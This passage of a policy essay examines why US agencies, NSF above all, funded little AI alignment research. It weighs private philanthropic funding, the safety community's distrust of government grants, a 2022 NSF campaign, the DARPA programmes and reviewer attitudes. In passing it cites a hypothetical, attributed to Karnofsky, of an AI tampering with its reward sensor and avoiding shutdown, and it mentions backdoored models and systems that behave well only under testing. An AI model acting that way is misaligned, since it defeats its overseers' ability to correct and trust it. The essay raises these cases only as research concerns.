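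Private grants could nevertheless be large enough to reduce a university group's need for government money. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI about $5.6 million when it opened in 2016, and in 2021 it added $11 million over five years, or $2.2 million a year. To match the second grant, the centre's professors would have had to hold about 13 typical NSF computer science awards at once. At a 24% success rate, that means writing about 54 proposals, or roughly 6,500 hours of work. They could have competed for one of NSF's larger centre grants instead, but that would also have taken a great deal of preparation. If private money stopped any American professors from applying for government alignment grants, it was most likely those at Berkeley. They did not give up federal money altogether, since the group's best-known papers from 2016 and 2017 acknowledged both federal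 and private support.

Private money had also spread well beyond Berkeley by the end of the period. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $14.5 million through *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Of the 24 recipients it named, 19 worked at universities or similar research institutes, including Stanford, Princeton, and Georgia Tech. Only two of them, Bowman and Hadfield-Menell, were among the eight alignment professors counted earlier. Most of the others were established in machine learning or language processing, fields that NSF routinely funds.

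These professors could easily have kept applying to NSF for their usual research and used the private grant for alignment. Their total federal income would not have changed, but NSF would have received no alignment proposals from them. This substitution is harder to see than a professor giving up on federal grants. Tenure and overhead incentives do little to prevent it, because a CAREER award for ordinary machine learning satisfies a tenure committee as well as one for alignment.

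By a rough estimate, the private grants displaced about $700,000 a year in NSF funding, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2022. Seventeen of the 19 professors worked in the United States. If each would otherwise have sent NSF one alignment proposal, and the proposals had succeeded at the directorate's usual 24%, they would have won about four awards worth $2.1 million in total, which I spread over three years. The estimate leaves out professors who got private money through other grants. It also assumes that reviewers would have treated alignment like any other topic. If they were hostile, as in the demand-side explanation, the private grants displaced even less.

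NSF also had a quicker route, its EAGER grants, which should have appealed to professors with unusual ideas. These grants support early work on untested but potentially transformative ideas, and NSF staff can approve them without outside reviewers. They were worth up to $300,000 over two years. In computer science, NSF funded 129 of 239 EAGER proposals in 2017 and 59 of 64 in 2021. These rates are high partly because applicants first had to discuss the idea with an NSF programme officer, so many weak or unwelcome ideas never became proposals. A professor with a sympathetic programme officer could have had better odds than at any of the private funds, but the success rates don't show whether many programme officers were sympathetic to alignment.

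### The glut of 2021 and 2022

By 2022 donors were saying that they had more money than good applicants. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said that the fund was limited far more by a lack of great applications than by a lack of money, and urged people to apply. In a forum discussion about whether to encourage NSF to fund AI safety, one participant counted at least four major groups of donors linked to effective altruism, all struggling to spend their money well. The participant thought awards had become predictable enough for a researcher to build a career on just one of these funders. The participant also doubted that NSF could be persuaded to spend $170 million on AI safety in 2023, and was fairly sure that private donors would cover the whole amount if there were enough good proposals.

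The Future Fund's spending supports this view. It set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors to spend in about six months from April 2022. By mid-June, fewer than half of the regrantors had made any grants. Together they had made 168, worth about $31 million, of which $11 million went to AI. The fund had also hoped that its open call would attract capable founders from outside the effective altruism movement, but it found few. Most of the applications it liked came from people who already belonged to the movement or worked on its priorities.

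The glut of private money started later than donors' comments might suggest. The Long-Term Future Fund spent $1.4 million in all of 2020, according to its grant report *May 2021* (2021). It hoped to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021 but didn't have the money. Bergal had warned in March that that month's grant round would use up most of the balance, and the fund asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for up to $1.5 million more. By July it had received $675,000. So at least one of the main funders of independent researchers was short of cash a few months before managers began to complain about a lack of applicants.

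Private donors also rejected many applicants. A reader asked Bergal how there could be plenty of money for AI safety when a fund turned down about 80% of applications. She answered that many of the people it rejected could probably do useful work with guidance, but that there were too few experienced researchers to provide it. The plentiful private money therefore helped only people whom donors considered ready to do good research. These people had the best chance of winning a government grant, but the private money gave them the least reason to apply for one. The people whom donors rejected had good reason to look elsewhere, but most of them had no university post and a thin record, which would have counted against them at NSF too.

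Private money became plentiful in the second half of 2021 and much less so in November 2022, when the Future Fund's parent company went bankrupt. NSF takes about six months to decide on a proposal, so if professors skipped applications in late 2021 because donors were generous, government funding would have fallen in mid-2022 at the earliest. Most of the years in which agencies funded almost no alignment research came before that.

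### When private money was scarce

Government funding was just as low when donors had little to offer. The field's two main institutes were MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2015 Open Philanthropy put their annual budgets at about $1 million each. The Oxford figure was for 2013, when the institute had about £700,000 to spend. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, slightly less than in 2013, when a single donor gave about $525,000. Together the two institutes had an income of about $2.2 million.

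Matching them would have taken very little government money. The median NSF computer science award in 2014 was worth $166,000 a year, so about 13 running at the same time would have been enough. The directorate made 1,680 new awards that year.

NSF's terms were also no worse then than later. The directorate funded 23% of proposals each year from 2014 to 2016. According to NSF's *Report to the National Science Board* (2017), the agency decided 77% of its proposals within six months in 2016, and researchers had submitted 2.4 research proposals on average before they received an award. By NSF's estimate, those proposals took nearly 290 hours to write, which is a lot, but researchers across computer science put up with it. Private money for alignment was harder to get. More than 300 applicants asked FLI for nearly $100 million in 2015, about ten times what Elon Musk had donated for the competition.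 A professor who wanted to study alignment in 2014 had no generous donor to turn to, and the formula would have favoured NSF by a wide margin.

Something other than private money must have kept government funding for alignment research low in the early years, when much less private money was available. Open Philanthropy alone gave about $73 million for AI safety in 2022, many times what the whole field had in 2014. If private money had been the main thing keeping researchers away from agencies, we would expect government grants in the early years, followed by a decline as donors became richer. Instead, government funding started close to zero and stayed there.

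The objection is weaker for MIRI than for academics. Private money was scarce overall, but there were also very few people to spend it on. Donors covered most of MIRI's costs, and its reserve in 2016 was enough for about a year and a half of spending, so it had no pressing need for a government grant even in the lean years. Private money could have taken the place of government grants at MIRI from the beginning, though MIRI would have struggled at merit review anyway.

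Only about four professors worked mainly on alignment in 2016, so government funding would have been tiny whether or not donors had money to offer. The early years are therefore limited evidence about the effect of private money. The shortage of eligible researchers may have kept government funding low at first, and private money may have become the cause once universities had hired more of them. Agencies may instead have been unreceptive all along, in which case neither the shortage nor private money mattered much. Low funding in every year is consistent with both accounts.

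Declined NSF proposals would help to separate the two explanations. If academics who failed to get private money in 2015 had then sent alignment proposals to NSF and been declined, the agency's reviewers would look like the main obstacle. If they had sent none, the researchers' own choices, or their expectations of reviewers, would look more responsible. But NSF does not publish declined proposals, and its totals are too large to help. The computer science directorate handled 267 more proposals in 2016 than in 2015, out of more than 8,000, and nobody outside NSF can tell whether any of them were about alignment.

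The substitution of private for government money therefore matters most as an explanation between 2016, when Open Philanthropy began to fund a university centre for alignment at Berkeley, and the end of 2022. For most of those years it applied mainly at Berkeley and among people without university posts. It probably affected a wider group of professors only in the last year or two, when Open Philanthropy was offering them several hundred thousand dollars each for alignment work that they had never proposed to NSF.

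## Distrust of government money within the safety community

Some researchers and donors did not want government agencies involved in AI safety at all. If many of the people who could have won grants felt this way, government funding would have stayed low even when private money was scarce. Most of the written evidence comes from early 2022. In *Action*, Evan Murphy (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where much of the safety community's discussion takes place, to help persuade NSF to fund AI safety. Several replied that they would rather NSF stayed away, and explained why.

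### Why some people wanted government kept out

Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good, partly because he believed its grants would distort research. He had talked to several people at effective altruism and alignment organisations who had accepted money from NSF or other government bodies. As far as he could tell, all of them regretted it because the funding had badly distorted their work. He believed the same thing had happened to whole fields, such as nanotechnology.

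Habryka did not explain the comparison. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. The US government launched a large nanotechnology initiative in 2000, but most of the money went to chemistry and materials science at very small scales. Drexler's supporters tend to think that other scientists took over his label along with the funding. Many chemists thought his machines could never work, and if they were right, the money went to the better science. Someone who agrees with Drexler's supporters has reason to fear that government money would lead other researchers to take over the "alignment" label in the same way.

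A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described how NSF funding for AI safety might go wrong. NSF would choose reviewers with impressive qualifications but little understanding of the problem, and the best safety researchers would stick to private money. Most applicants would therefore be academics from neighbouring fields who could present their existing research as safety. They would dilute the field without helping it much, as the commenter thought had happened with AI ethics.

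Another commenter, on LessWrong, made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on relabeling. The commenter expected mainstream academics to adopt whatever approaches to alignment were dominant when they arrived, which would make better ones slow to catch on. If the field had stayed outside the mainstream for one more year and found a better approach first, academia might have solved the problem two years sooner. The commenter put the chance of something like this at 6% or more, and concluded only that people who introduce alignment to academia should take precautions.

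Habryka was less sure about his other worry, that prestigious research on the dangers of AGI might make countries or companies more likely to race to build it. A government that learns AGI could be dangerous also learns that it could be powerful, and may decide to try to build it first. Habryka found it plausible that publishing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been quite bad for the world, though he said he was still confused about the question.

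Murphy had expected an objection of this kind and quoted a November 2021 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky had been discussing whether national-security officials could convince their foreign counterparts that stealing the code for an AGI and running it would be as bad as a full nuclear launch. He doubted that anyone could do this and asked people to consult him before trying, because "it's easy for me to see how attempts could backfire". His warning concerned diplomacy between nuclear powers, so it is little evidence of whether he would have objected to a professor applying to NSF for an interpretability grant.

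Open Philanthropy's worry about government was regulation. In 2015, Karnofsky's team judged that people understood the risks too poorly for anyone to advocate rules. A year later, he wrote that regulating AI then would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it could slow down a technology that was doing a lot of good and posed few risks so far, or drive research underground or abroad. He believed that efforts to raise the profile of the risks had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which made bad regulation more likely, and that they could turn AI researchers who opposed regulation against the whole subject. He was wary of paying people to study the misuse of AI, since they would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible.

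Fear of regulation was not an argument against government research grants. The 2015 investigation included a guess that technical research was particularly unlikely to lead to regulation, because rules would seem less necessary if computer scientists were visibly taking the risks seriously. By that reasoning, a few professors with NSF grants for alignment would have been welcome. The fear could still have made donors reluctant to lobby for a grant programme, since they would have had to tell officials why the subject was urgent. Karnofsky did not give this as a reason, and mentioned government funders only briefly, as interested in the area but apparently "under heavy constraints".

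A LessWrong commenter worried that an agency might fund research that was itself dangerous, as with gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more infectious or harmful in order to study them. The commenter understood that the federal government had funded a substantial part of that research, though mostly through the National Institutes of Health rather than NSF, and asked whether NSF could stop people from using its grants for high-risk work. The commenter leaned only slightly against NSF. They expected that, most likely, a lot of money would go to pointless projects and a little to very valuable ones, and AI risk would fall overall, but the possible harms seemed to them much larger than the possible benefits.

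### The campaign to win over NSF

Murphy's request was modest. NSF's Convergence Accelerator funds teams from universities, companies and charities to turn research into something the public can use, and it chooses new topics each year. On 13 December 2021, NSF issued a request for information to gather ideas for the program's 2023 topics (NSF, 2021).

NSF was asking for ideas for topics, not research proposals. Anyone interested could fill in an online questionnaire by 28 February 2022, describing a societal need, the disciplines and organisations that would have to work on it, and results that a team could deliver in three years. NSF planned to invite up to 12 respondents for further discussion, then pay for workshops on promising ideas and use the findings to choose the topics. It told prospective respondents that it wanted broad topics that built on foundational research, needed several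 disciplines and could affect society on a large scale.

Most of the obstacles described so far did not apply here. Respondents did not need a faculty post, a 15-page project description or audited accounts, although NSF asked for their institutional affiliation. Independent researchers and staff at small institutes could take part, so those who did not were probably doubtful, indifferent or unaware of the scheme.

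Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut with long experience of NSF, proposed a campaign. According to *Shiri Dori-Hacohen*, a profile by the disability network Diversability, she has acquired and managed more than $7.7 million in NSF funding. She wrote to an AI safety mailing list run by 80,000 Hours, urging several people to submit distinct but related ideas. She said a large group of grant holders had done this a couple of years earlier, and their coordinated response had led NSF to choose disinformation as one of two topics for 2021. This brought $9 million in federal funding, part of it for her own research.

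The sum is about right. NSF made awards to 12 teams in the first phase of the topic, which was called Trust and Authenticity in Communications Systems. Each team received $749,000, according to the University of Washington, whose researchers were among the winners, for a total of just under $9 million. It is harder to confirm that the coordinated response led NSF to choose the topic. NSF described it as complementing efforts across the federal government to combat misinformation, so the agency may have been inclined to choose it anyway.

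Dori-Hacohen argued that the campaign was worthwhile even if it had little chance of success. Suppose that 20 people each spent five hours on their responses and together raised the chance of an AI safety topic by five percentage points. If the topic was worth $9 million, the expected gain would be $450,000 for 100 hours of work, or $4,500 an hour, compared with the $557 an hour that the professor in the earlier example could expect from an ordinary NSF proposal. These inputs are invented, and the money would go to the field rather than to the respondents, but the inputs would have to be far too optimistic for the effort not to be worthwhile. She added that the responses might persuade NSF's programme managers that AI safety mattered, even if they chose something else for 2023.

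On 20 January 2022, Murphy posted the argument with a short form for volunteers. Murphy agreed that talking to governments about existential risk could backfire in general, but did not think this applied to a request for research topics. Murphy reasoned that the campaign was meant to create grants and was unlikely to directly affect policy or regulation, and that NSF had a reputation for handling research questions thoughtfully.

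### Objections and replies

Much of the argument that followed concerned whether the field needed the money. Habryka pointed out that donors already had so much to spend that even a substantial NSF contribution would make little difference. Murphy's supporters answered that a new wave of researchers could quickly use up the surplus, and that the NSF money would not arrive until 2023 anyway. Habryka saw no substantial chance of the surplus running out in the next few years, because funding was growing much faster than the supply of people to hire. FTX went bankrupt ten months after Murphy's post.

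Another participant did not think government money was useful even as insurance. They argued that if all the big donors suddenly stopped funding AI safety, the donors would probably have found compelling new reasons to stop, and the field would then deserve to shrink. This argument does not consider that donors could run out of money without changing their minds.

Supporters and sceptics both thought that status might matter more than money. Other academics and officials take an NSF grant as a sign that a subject is a legitimate line of research. One of the campaigners thought this was among the biggest benefits, and that the safety community exaggerated the perverse incentives in academia and undervalued having many more very intelligent people work on the problem. The commenter who raised gain-of-function research partly agreed, and thought the right kind of person could do valuable work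 and still succeed in most fields. But the commenter also thought that a flood of papers that missed the point could make it harder to convince policymakers that AI risk was a serious subject.

A supporter of the campaign suggested, as a compromise, that respondents ask NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Most alignment researchers seemed to agree that this was useful, and such concrete work left less room for relabelling. The compromise would have answered the objection about diluting the field, but not Habryka's claim that government money distorted research even when the recipients understood the problem.

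Readers seem to have been mildly in favour. Murphy's post had a score of +20 on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the score is upvotes minus downvotes, with established users' votes counting for more, so it does not show how many people voted or how divided they were. One supporter who followed the discussion on both forums concluded from the votes and comments that many readers backed the effort and some had definite concerns.

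### What NSF did with the idea

NSF's support for AI safety went as far as a workshop. In September 2022, it began a $93,856 grant for a meeting at Berkeley on making AI safe for the public good. NSF called the subject "very relevant and ambitious" and noted that engineering and computing researchers had given it little attention. The plan was for about 50 people from universities, companies, charities and governments to attend, in person or by video.

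The meeting, held on 7–9 October, aimed to draw up a research programme for making AI controllable, interpretable and provably safe, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*. Stuart Russell gave the introductory talk on how to keep AI systems safe as they become far more capable. Other speakers covered formal verification, AI policy and building AI systems from components with well-defined meanings. One question for discussion was how to secure the world's computers so that unsafe AI systems could not run on them.

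This was close to what the safety community meant by alignment, and the speakers had not just relabelled other work. But it was one of several approaches, and it heavily emphasized mathematical proof. People who doubted that anyone could formally specify "doesn't manipulate us" would have had doubts about this agenda too.

NSF also paid for a "sibling" workshop on the ethical design of AI, held in September and October. The participants recommended in Pazzani and Raschid's *Workshop Report* that NSF make ethical AI design a 2023 topic. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, NSF would use the reports from both workshops to decide whether to create a grant programme worth up to $40 million over three years. That is about $13 million a year, less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy was spending on AI safety at the time.

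NSF chose equitable water supplies, chemical sensors and designs inspired by nature as its topics for 2023. Its published explanation covers only the winners, so we don't know why it passed over AI safety. Losing at this stage was not unusual. NSF had initially planned to invite up to 12 respondents, and it named five workshops that had fed into the three winning topics. If it invited 12 and each held a workshop, more than half of the ideas that got this far failed.

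It is also unclear whether the forum campaign had anything to do with the workshop. Neither NSF nor the Berkeley centre mentioned the campaign when describing the workshop. The centre already had good government contacts, and its director, Russell, was one of the world's best-known AI researchers, so it could easily have answered NSF's request without prompting. NSF does not publish the responses it received, and Murphy's post does not show how many of the volunteers sent one.

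### Whether distrust changed what people did

None of the objectors named a researcher who had turned down a government grant, or given up on an application, out of distrust. The closest evidence is Habryka's account of people who took government money and regretted it. He did not identify them or describe their projects, and as a known sceptic he probably hears more complaints about government funders than praise. His account implies that distrust had not stopped these people from applying, though it may have stopped them from applying again or put off colleagues who heard about their experience.

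The professors best placed to apply did take government money. Berkeley's alignment researchers had accepted federal support for years, and their centre took NSF's workshop grant a few months after the argument on the forums. By refusing, they would have given up much more money than people who had little chance of a grant, such as independent researchers. The strongest opposition to government money may therefore have come from people whose refusal had little effect on how much of it reached the field.

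Distrust could have mattered most at non-profits, which were eligible for government grants but whose researchers did not need them for tenure. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, is the obvious candidate, but its loyal donors and poor prospects at merit review are enough to explain why it did not depend on government grants.

Distrust might also have stopped the community from asking agencies for programmes. Before the 2023 round, NSF had asked the public to suggest Convergence Accelerator topics for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Disinformation researchers used one of those requests, but there is no sign of a similar campaign for AI safety. Distrust could explain this, but it seems more likely that few people in the safety community knew about the scheme. Dori-Hacohen knew how it worked because she held one of its grants.

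The objections did not stop people once they knew about the funding. Murphy and Dori-Hacohen went ahead with their appeal, and others worked with NSF on the separate safety programme that opened in 2023. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* reports that this programme followed a year of negotiation. Another forum post, *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, invited professors and established laboratories to join a private group that would coordinate applications to NSF and Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The author hoped to win funding and to improve government grant-makers' understanding of the subject. Horizon Europe began in 2021, so the post is no older than that and does not show what people were doing in earlier years.

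The evidence of distrust also comes mostly from late in the period. Yudkowsky's warning dates from November 2021 and Habryka's objections from early 2022, when agencies had already gone many years funding almost no alignment research. Habryka's argument that the field already had enough money could not have applied in 2014, when donors were giving far less. His argument about distorted research could have applied at any time, but there is no record of how many people shared that view in 2014. Karnofsky's remarks from 2015 and 2016 are the main early evidence, but they were about regulation.

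A forum thread is also weak evidence of how a whole community behaved. A handful of people wrote the objections, most readers wrote nothing, and explaining a concern takes more effort than voting for a post. The lack of earlier objections doesn't prove that people trusted the government, either, because they had little reason to write against NSF funding until somebody proposed asking for it.

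## What government agencies were willing to fund

Researchers who avoided government money could have reduced alignment funding only if agencies were willing to provide it. The demand-side explanation is that agencies were not willing. It combines three claims, any one of which could be true without the others: no agency invited work on alignment, expert reviewers would have rejected it, and the officials who design research programmes did not know or care about the problem.

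### What the federal research plans asked for

In October 2016, the White House published a strategic plan for federal AI research. The plan came from NITRD, through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. One of its seven strategies was to make AI systems safe and secure, and the plan gave four reasons why this was hard. Systems would meet conditions that nobody had tested. Systems that kept learning after release might behave unpredictably. The way people used a system could affect its safety. Programmers might fail to translate what they wanted into computer instructions, so that a system's goals differed from the intended ones. The plan called this last problem "goal misspecification", and Garfinkel's house-cleaning robot is an example of it.

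They also wrote a paragraph on long-term safety and "value-alignment". AI systems might eventually rewrite much of their own software, so the officials called for research on four ways to keep such systems safe:

- architectures that monitor whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
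- value frameworks that provably survive when a system modifies itself

This was alignment research by almost any definition. Berkeley's alignment group was already working on value learning, and MIRI was working on self-modifying systems. The officials also cited texts that the safety community read, including FLI's open letter on research priorities, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk that Yampolskiy co-wrote.

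But the plan provided no money. NITRD left agencies to work out "detailed roadmaps" later, and the plan covered the four long-term topics in a single paragraph. Agencies could satisfy the safety strategy with work on explanation, verification or security, which had their own paragraphs and were much easier to turn into a programme.

When the Trump administration updated the plan in 2019, it reprinted the long-term paragraph word for word. It added that methods for evaluating and containing AI would have to keep up with its capabilities, and that human designers' goals should define what counts as safe. Another chapter described building human values into AI systems as an open research area. GCRI (2022), a think tank on catastrophic risks, quoted this line with approval in March 2022 comments to the White House science office, but attributed it to the 2016 plan.

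The update also listed examples of what agencies had done under each strategy since 2016. Under safety and security, the examples were guidance on automated vehicles, two programmes on AI security at IARPA (the intelligence agencies' research arm), a DARPA programme on deceptive attacks, and a general commitment by the Department of Defense to lead in military ethics and AI safety. None of them was about value learning, confinement or self-modification. The list was not exhaustive, but officials had good reason to include any long-term safety programme they had.

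In the chapter on ethics, officials reported that research conferences on fairness, accountability and transparency had flourished since 2016, and that agencies had responded with new programmes. Alignment had no comparable academic community in 2019, and agencies may have offered it no programme partly because so few professors worked on it.

### The programmes agencies offered

The table lists the main federal programmes on safety research related to alignment. The fiscal year 2020 figures are what DARPA requested from Congress, not what it spent.

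| Programme | Timing | Money | Subject | Would an alignment proposal have fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, Explainable AI | Solicitation in 2016, research 2017–2021 | $17.4 million in 2018, $18.8 million in 2019, $26.1 million requested for 2020 | AI that can explain its decisions to users | Partly, if about transparency |
| DARPA, Assured Autonomy | Running by 2018 | $15.7 million in 2018, $17.5 million in 2019, $25.6 million requested for 2020 | Safety guarantees for autonomous systems that learn | Partly, if about verification or safe learning |
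| DARPA, GARD | Announced February 2019 | No figure available | Defences against attempts to deceive AI | Only if about robustness |
| IARPA, TrojAI | Announced December 2018 | No figure available | Detecting hidden triggers in trained models | Only if about detecting hidden behaviour |
| NSF, Robust Intelligence | Standing programme | No figure available | Machine intelligence in realistic settings | Yes |
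| NSF, Smart and Autonomous Systems | From 2016 | No figure available | Robots and other physical systems that work without an operator | Yes, if about physical systems |
| NSF and Amazon, Fairness in AI | From 2019 | Up to $20 million over three years | Bias, transparency and accountability | Rarely |

DARPA was already planning Explainable AI in 2015 and published the solicitation two months before the White House plan, so the plan did not prompt it. The agency wanted soldiers to be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI, according to the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Scherlis listed three ways to do this in DARPA slides from 2020. A team could train a model to learn features that people recognise, build a model whose structure people can follow, or infer a simpler model that explains the behaviour of any existing one.

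DARPA's program overlapped with alignment research, which also includes a large amount of interpretability work, but the two had different tests of success. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reported that the teams were testing whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. An alignment researcher mainly wants to know whether an explanation is true, especially if the system might be pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. A convincing but false explanation could raise trust and still help with routine tasks. DARPA wanted trust to be appropriate, so it would have valued explanations that exposed a bad system, but a proposal to look for hidden goals would have had to show how this helped a military user.

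The terms also differed from those of an ordinary research grant. DARPA's 2016 solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, offered contracts and cooperative agreements and ruled out grants. Daigle (2017) reported in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project* that a team led by the company Charles River Analytics had won a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million, or about $2 million a year, which is twelve times the typical NSF computer science award. A professor could join such a team, but would have had to build what the contract specified.

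DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme had aims closer to alignment. The agency's budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), stated that existing testing and verification methods worked only for systems that did not learn and that operated in well-understood environments. The programme's teams were developing algorithms that enforce safety constraints while a system learns, and planned monitors to detect when its surroundings no longer resemble those it was trained in. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) explained that this work was needed because machine learning is inherently unpredictable and formal safety assurances had lagged behind the technology. The intended uses were military, and DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* mentions the Army's wish for autonomous systems that help with logistics, protecting troops and keeping track of a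 battlefield.

These methods can check only what somebody has specified, a problem that one of Leech's commenters raised. Karnofsky gave the example of a system trained to maximise a reward signal. If capable enough, the system might tamper with its own reward sensor so that the sensor always reports the maximum, and then try to avoid being switched off. A verification tool would not flag this unless someone had thought of it.

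GARD and TrojAI both dealt with attackers. GARD aimed to make AI robust against deliberate deception, such as altered images that fool a classifier. TrojAI aimed to detect models that someone had sabotaged during training so that they behaved normally until they encountered a particular trigger. Alignment researchers have a similar worry, that a misaligned system might behave well under testing and badly afterwards, and they could have proposed work on detecting either kind of model. But in TrojAI a person had planted the bad behaviour, whereas alignment researchers fear that training could produce it by accident.

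Another programme in DARPA's budget, Human-Machine Symbiosis, also sounded like alignment. It had $8.6 million in 2019 and a request for $16.9 million in 2020, and it included plans for "human-aligned agent technologies" that would learn to help individual operators with planning tasks. Learning what an operator wants is a form of value learning. But the stated purpose was to make machines better teammates, with no mention of what would happen if they became much more capable than the people they worked with.

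Karnofsky's essay of May 2016 listed the technical problems he thought people could already work on: value learning, preventing trained agents from behaving in undesirable ways such as seizing control of their rewards, making machine learning transparent and robust, formal verification, a theory of what powerful AI systems should be like, and a set of ideas from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. DARPA had substantial programmes on transparency and robustness and on formal verification, and some interest in value learning. Nobody was soliciting proposals on the rest.

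### How the money compared

DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programmes had a combined budget of $36.4 million in fiscal year 2019, almost as much as the roughly $40 million that McAleese estimated effective altruism donors gave to AI safety that year. DARPA wanted to raise the budget to $51.6 million in 2020. That would have been about 13% of the $409 million that, according to the trade publication Inside Defense, the agency was requesting for all AI research that year. The Federation of American Scientists estimated a similar share, 10 to 15%, for a broader set of topics at NSF.

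The US government was therefore willing to spend a lot on making AI safer, as long as the work helped it to use AI. The same DARPA budget shows the agency's priorities for new money. The programme area that included Explainable AI was due to grow from $96.9 million to $161.2 million in 2020. The increase was almost equal to the combined cost of three new programmes: $24.1 million to combine data from different sources automatically, $24.1 million to speed up military processes such as software approval, and $15.5 million to help analysts understand complex chains of events.

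Military AI research also concentrated on autonomy, meaning vehicles and other machines that act on their own. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, an analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that more than two-thirds of the military's AI research money was for autonomy and that there were gaps in basic AI research. A theoretical proposal about the goals of future general-purpose systems would have fallen into those gaps.

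Civilian agencies had more room in their budgets. Federal Budget IQ (2019), a budget news service, put their combined AI research request at $973.5 million for fiscal year 2020, the first year that agencies reported such figures. One per cent of that would have been $9.7 million, almost ten times McAleese's best guess for all academic safety funding from outside the effective altruism donors in 2022.

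### NSF's open door

NSF's Robust Intelligence programme, part of its computer science directorate, was open to proposals on almost any aspect of machine intelligence. Its scope did not exclude value learning or the other topics on Karnofsky's list, so the claim that no solicitation covered alignment is false if taken literally. A professor with a suitable post could have submitted an alignment proposal every year.

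However, being eligible for a general programme helps a field less than having a dedicated solicitation. A solicitation sets money aside for a topic, so applicants working on that topic compete with one another. In a standing programme, an alignment proposal competed with work on computer vision, language and planning, whose value most reviewers took for granted. A solicitation also attracts people who would not otherwise have thought of the topic.

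The Smart and Autonomous Systems programme, which NSF launched in 2016 for robots and other physical systems, came closest to inviting alignment research. NSF wanted these systems to be aware of their own limits, accept high-level instructions and behave ethically, among other qualities. A proposal on robots that learn their owners' preferences would have fitted well, and Dragan and Niekum both ran robotics laboratories. The programme offered little to researchers studying language models or the abstract theory of agents.

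NSF could create a programme for a young field with a social purpose, as it did with Fairness in AI, which it ran with Amazon. Each partner planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years. The programme's topics included transparency and accountability, so some interpretability work might have qualified. But applicants would have had to connect their research to bias or unequal treatment, which few alignment projects addressed.

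Other governments followed a similar pattern, though the evidence is thinner. From 2020, the European Union funded research networks on trustworthy AI under Horizon 2020, its 2014–2020 research programme. One of them worked on combining machine learning with logical reasoning. EU guidelines at the time emphasised human oversight, robustness, privacy and fairness. UK Research and Innovation launched a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems in 2020. Researchers in these countries could probably have found funding for work on verification or robustness, as in the United States, but neither programme was about catastrophic risk or the goals of highly capable systems. The European Research Council's grant to Bostrom shows that open competitions, where applicants choose the subject, sometimes funded work beyond these priorities.

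### How reviewers would have judged an alignment proposal

If NSF had no dedicated alignment programme, whether an alignment proposal was funded depended on merit review. An NSF programme officer sorts proposals by subject and recruits outside experts to read them, usually three to ten per proposal. Applicants can suggest reviewers or ask NSF to avoid particular people, but the officer makes the final choice. The experts rate each proposal from "Excellent" to "Poor" on its potential to advance knowledge ("intellectual merit") and to benefit society ("broader impacts"). They often meet as a panel to discuss and rank the proposals. The officer then recommends awards to a more senior official and may depart from the ranking, for instance to support a risky idea.

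Alignment was such a small field that program officers would have struggled to find qualified reviewers. NSF generally bars people from reviewing the work of recent co-authors and former doctoral students. An officer handling a proposal from Hadfield-Menell in 2021 could not have asked Russell, Dragan or Abbeel, who had supervised his doctorate, to review it. Two of the three were among the eight or so alignment professors at the time, and others had collaborated with the same group. Most of the panel would have had to come from ordinary machine learning or robotics.

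Machine learning researchers' views on AI risk are fairly well documented. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied, or 21% of those contacted. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system optimising an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme value, and may resist being switched off. They then said how important they thought the problem was.

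| Whether Russell's argument points to an important problem | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% |
| Not an important problem | 19% |
| Moderately important | 31% |
| Very important | 34% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% |

Of the respondents, 70% thought the problem was at least moderately important, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. These answers are evidence against the idea that mainstream researchers considered the whole subject absurd.

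Respondents were also asked how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem today compared with other problems in AI, a question more relevant to a grant panel, which has to choose between proposals. Sixty-three percent said it was less valuable or much less valuable, and only about 8% said it was more valuable. Most of these researchers evidently thought the problem was real but could wait.

A simple model shows how much this could have mattered. Suppose that a panel has three reviewers drawn at random from the survey's respondents, and that a proposal has a chance only if at least two of them think that alignment is as valuable as other problems. If a share p of researchers think so, the chance of getting such a panel is

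3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p at 37%, as in 2016, 31% of proposals would have had a sympathetic panel. If those proposals then succeeded at the directorate's usual rate of 24%, the overall success rate would have been about 7%.

When the research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with a new sample, the share of respondents who thought working on the problem was at least as valuable as working on other problems rose to about 60%. That would increase the chance of a sympathetic panel to 65% and the overall success rate to about 16%. A professor would still have done worse with an alignment proposal than with an ordinary one, but by a smaller margin.

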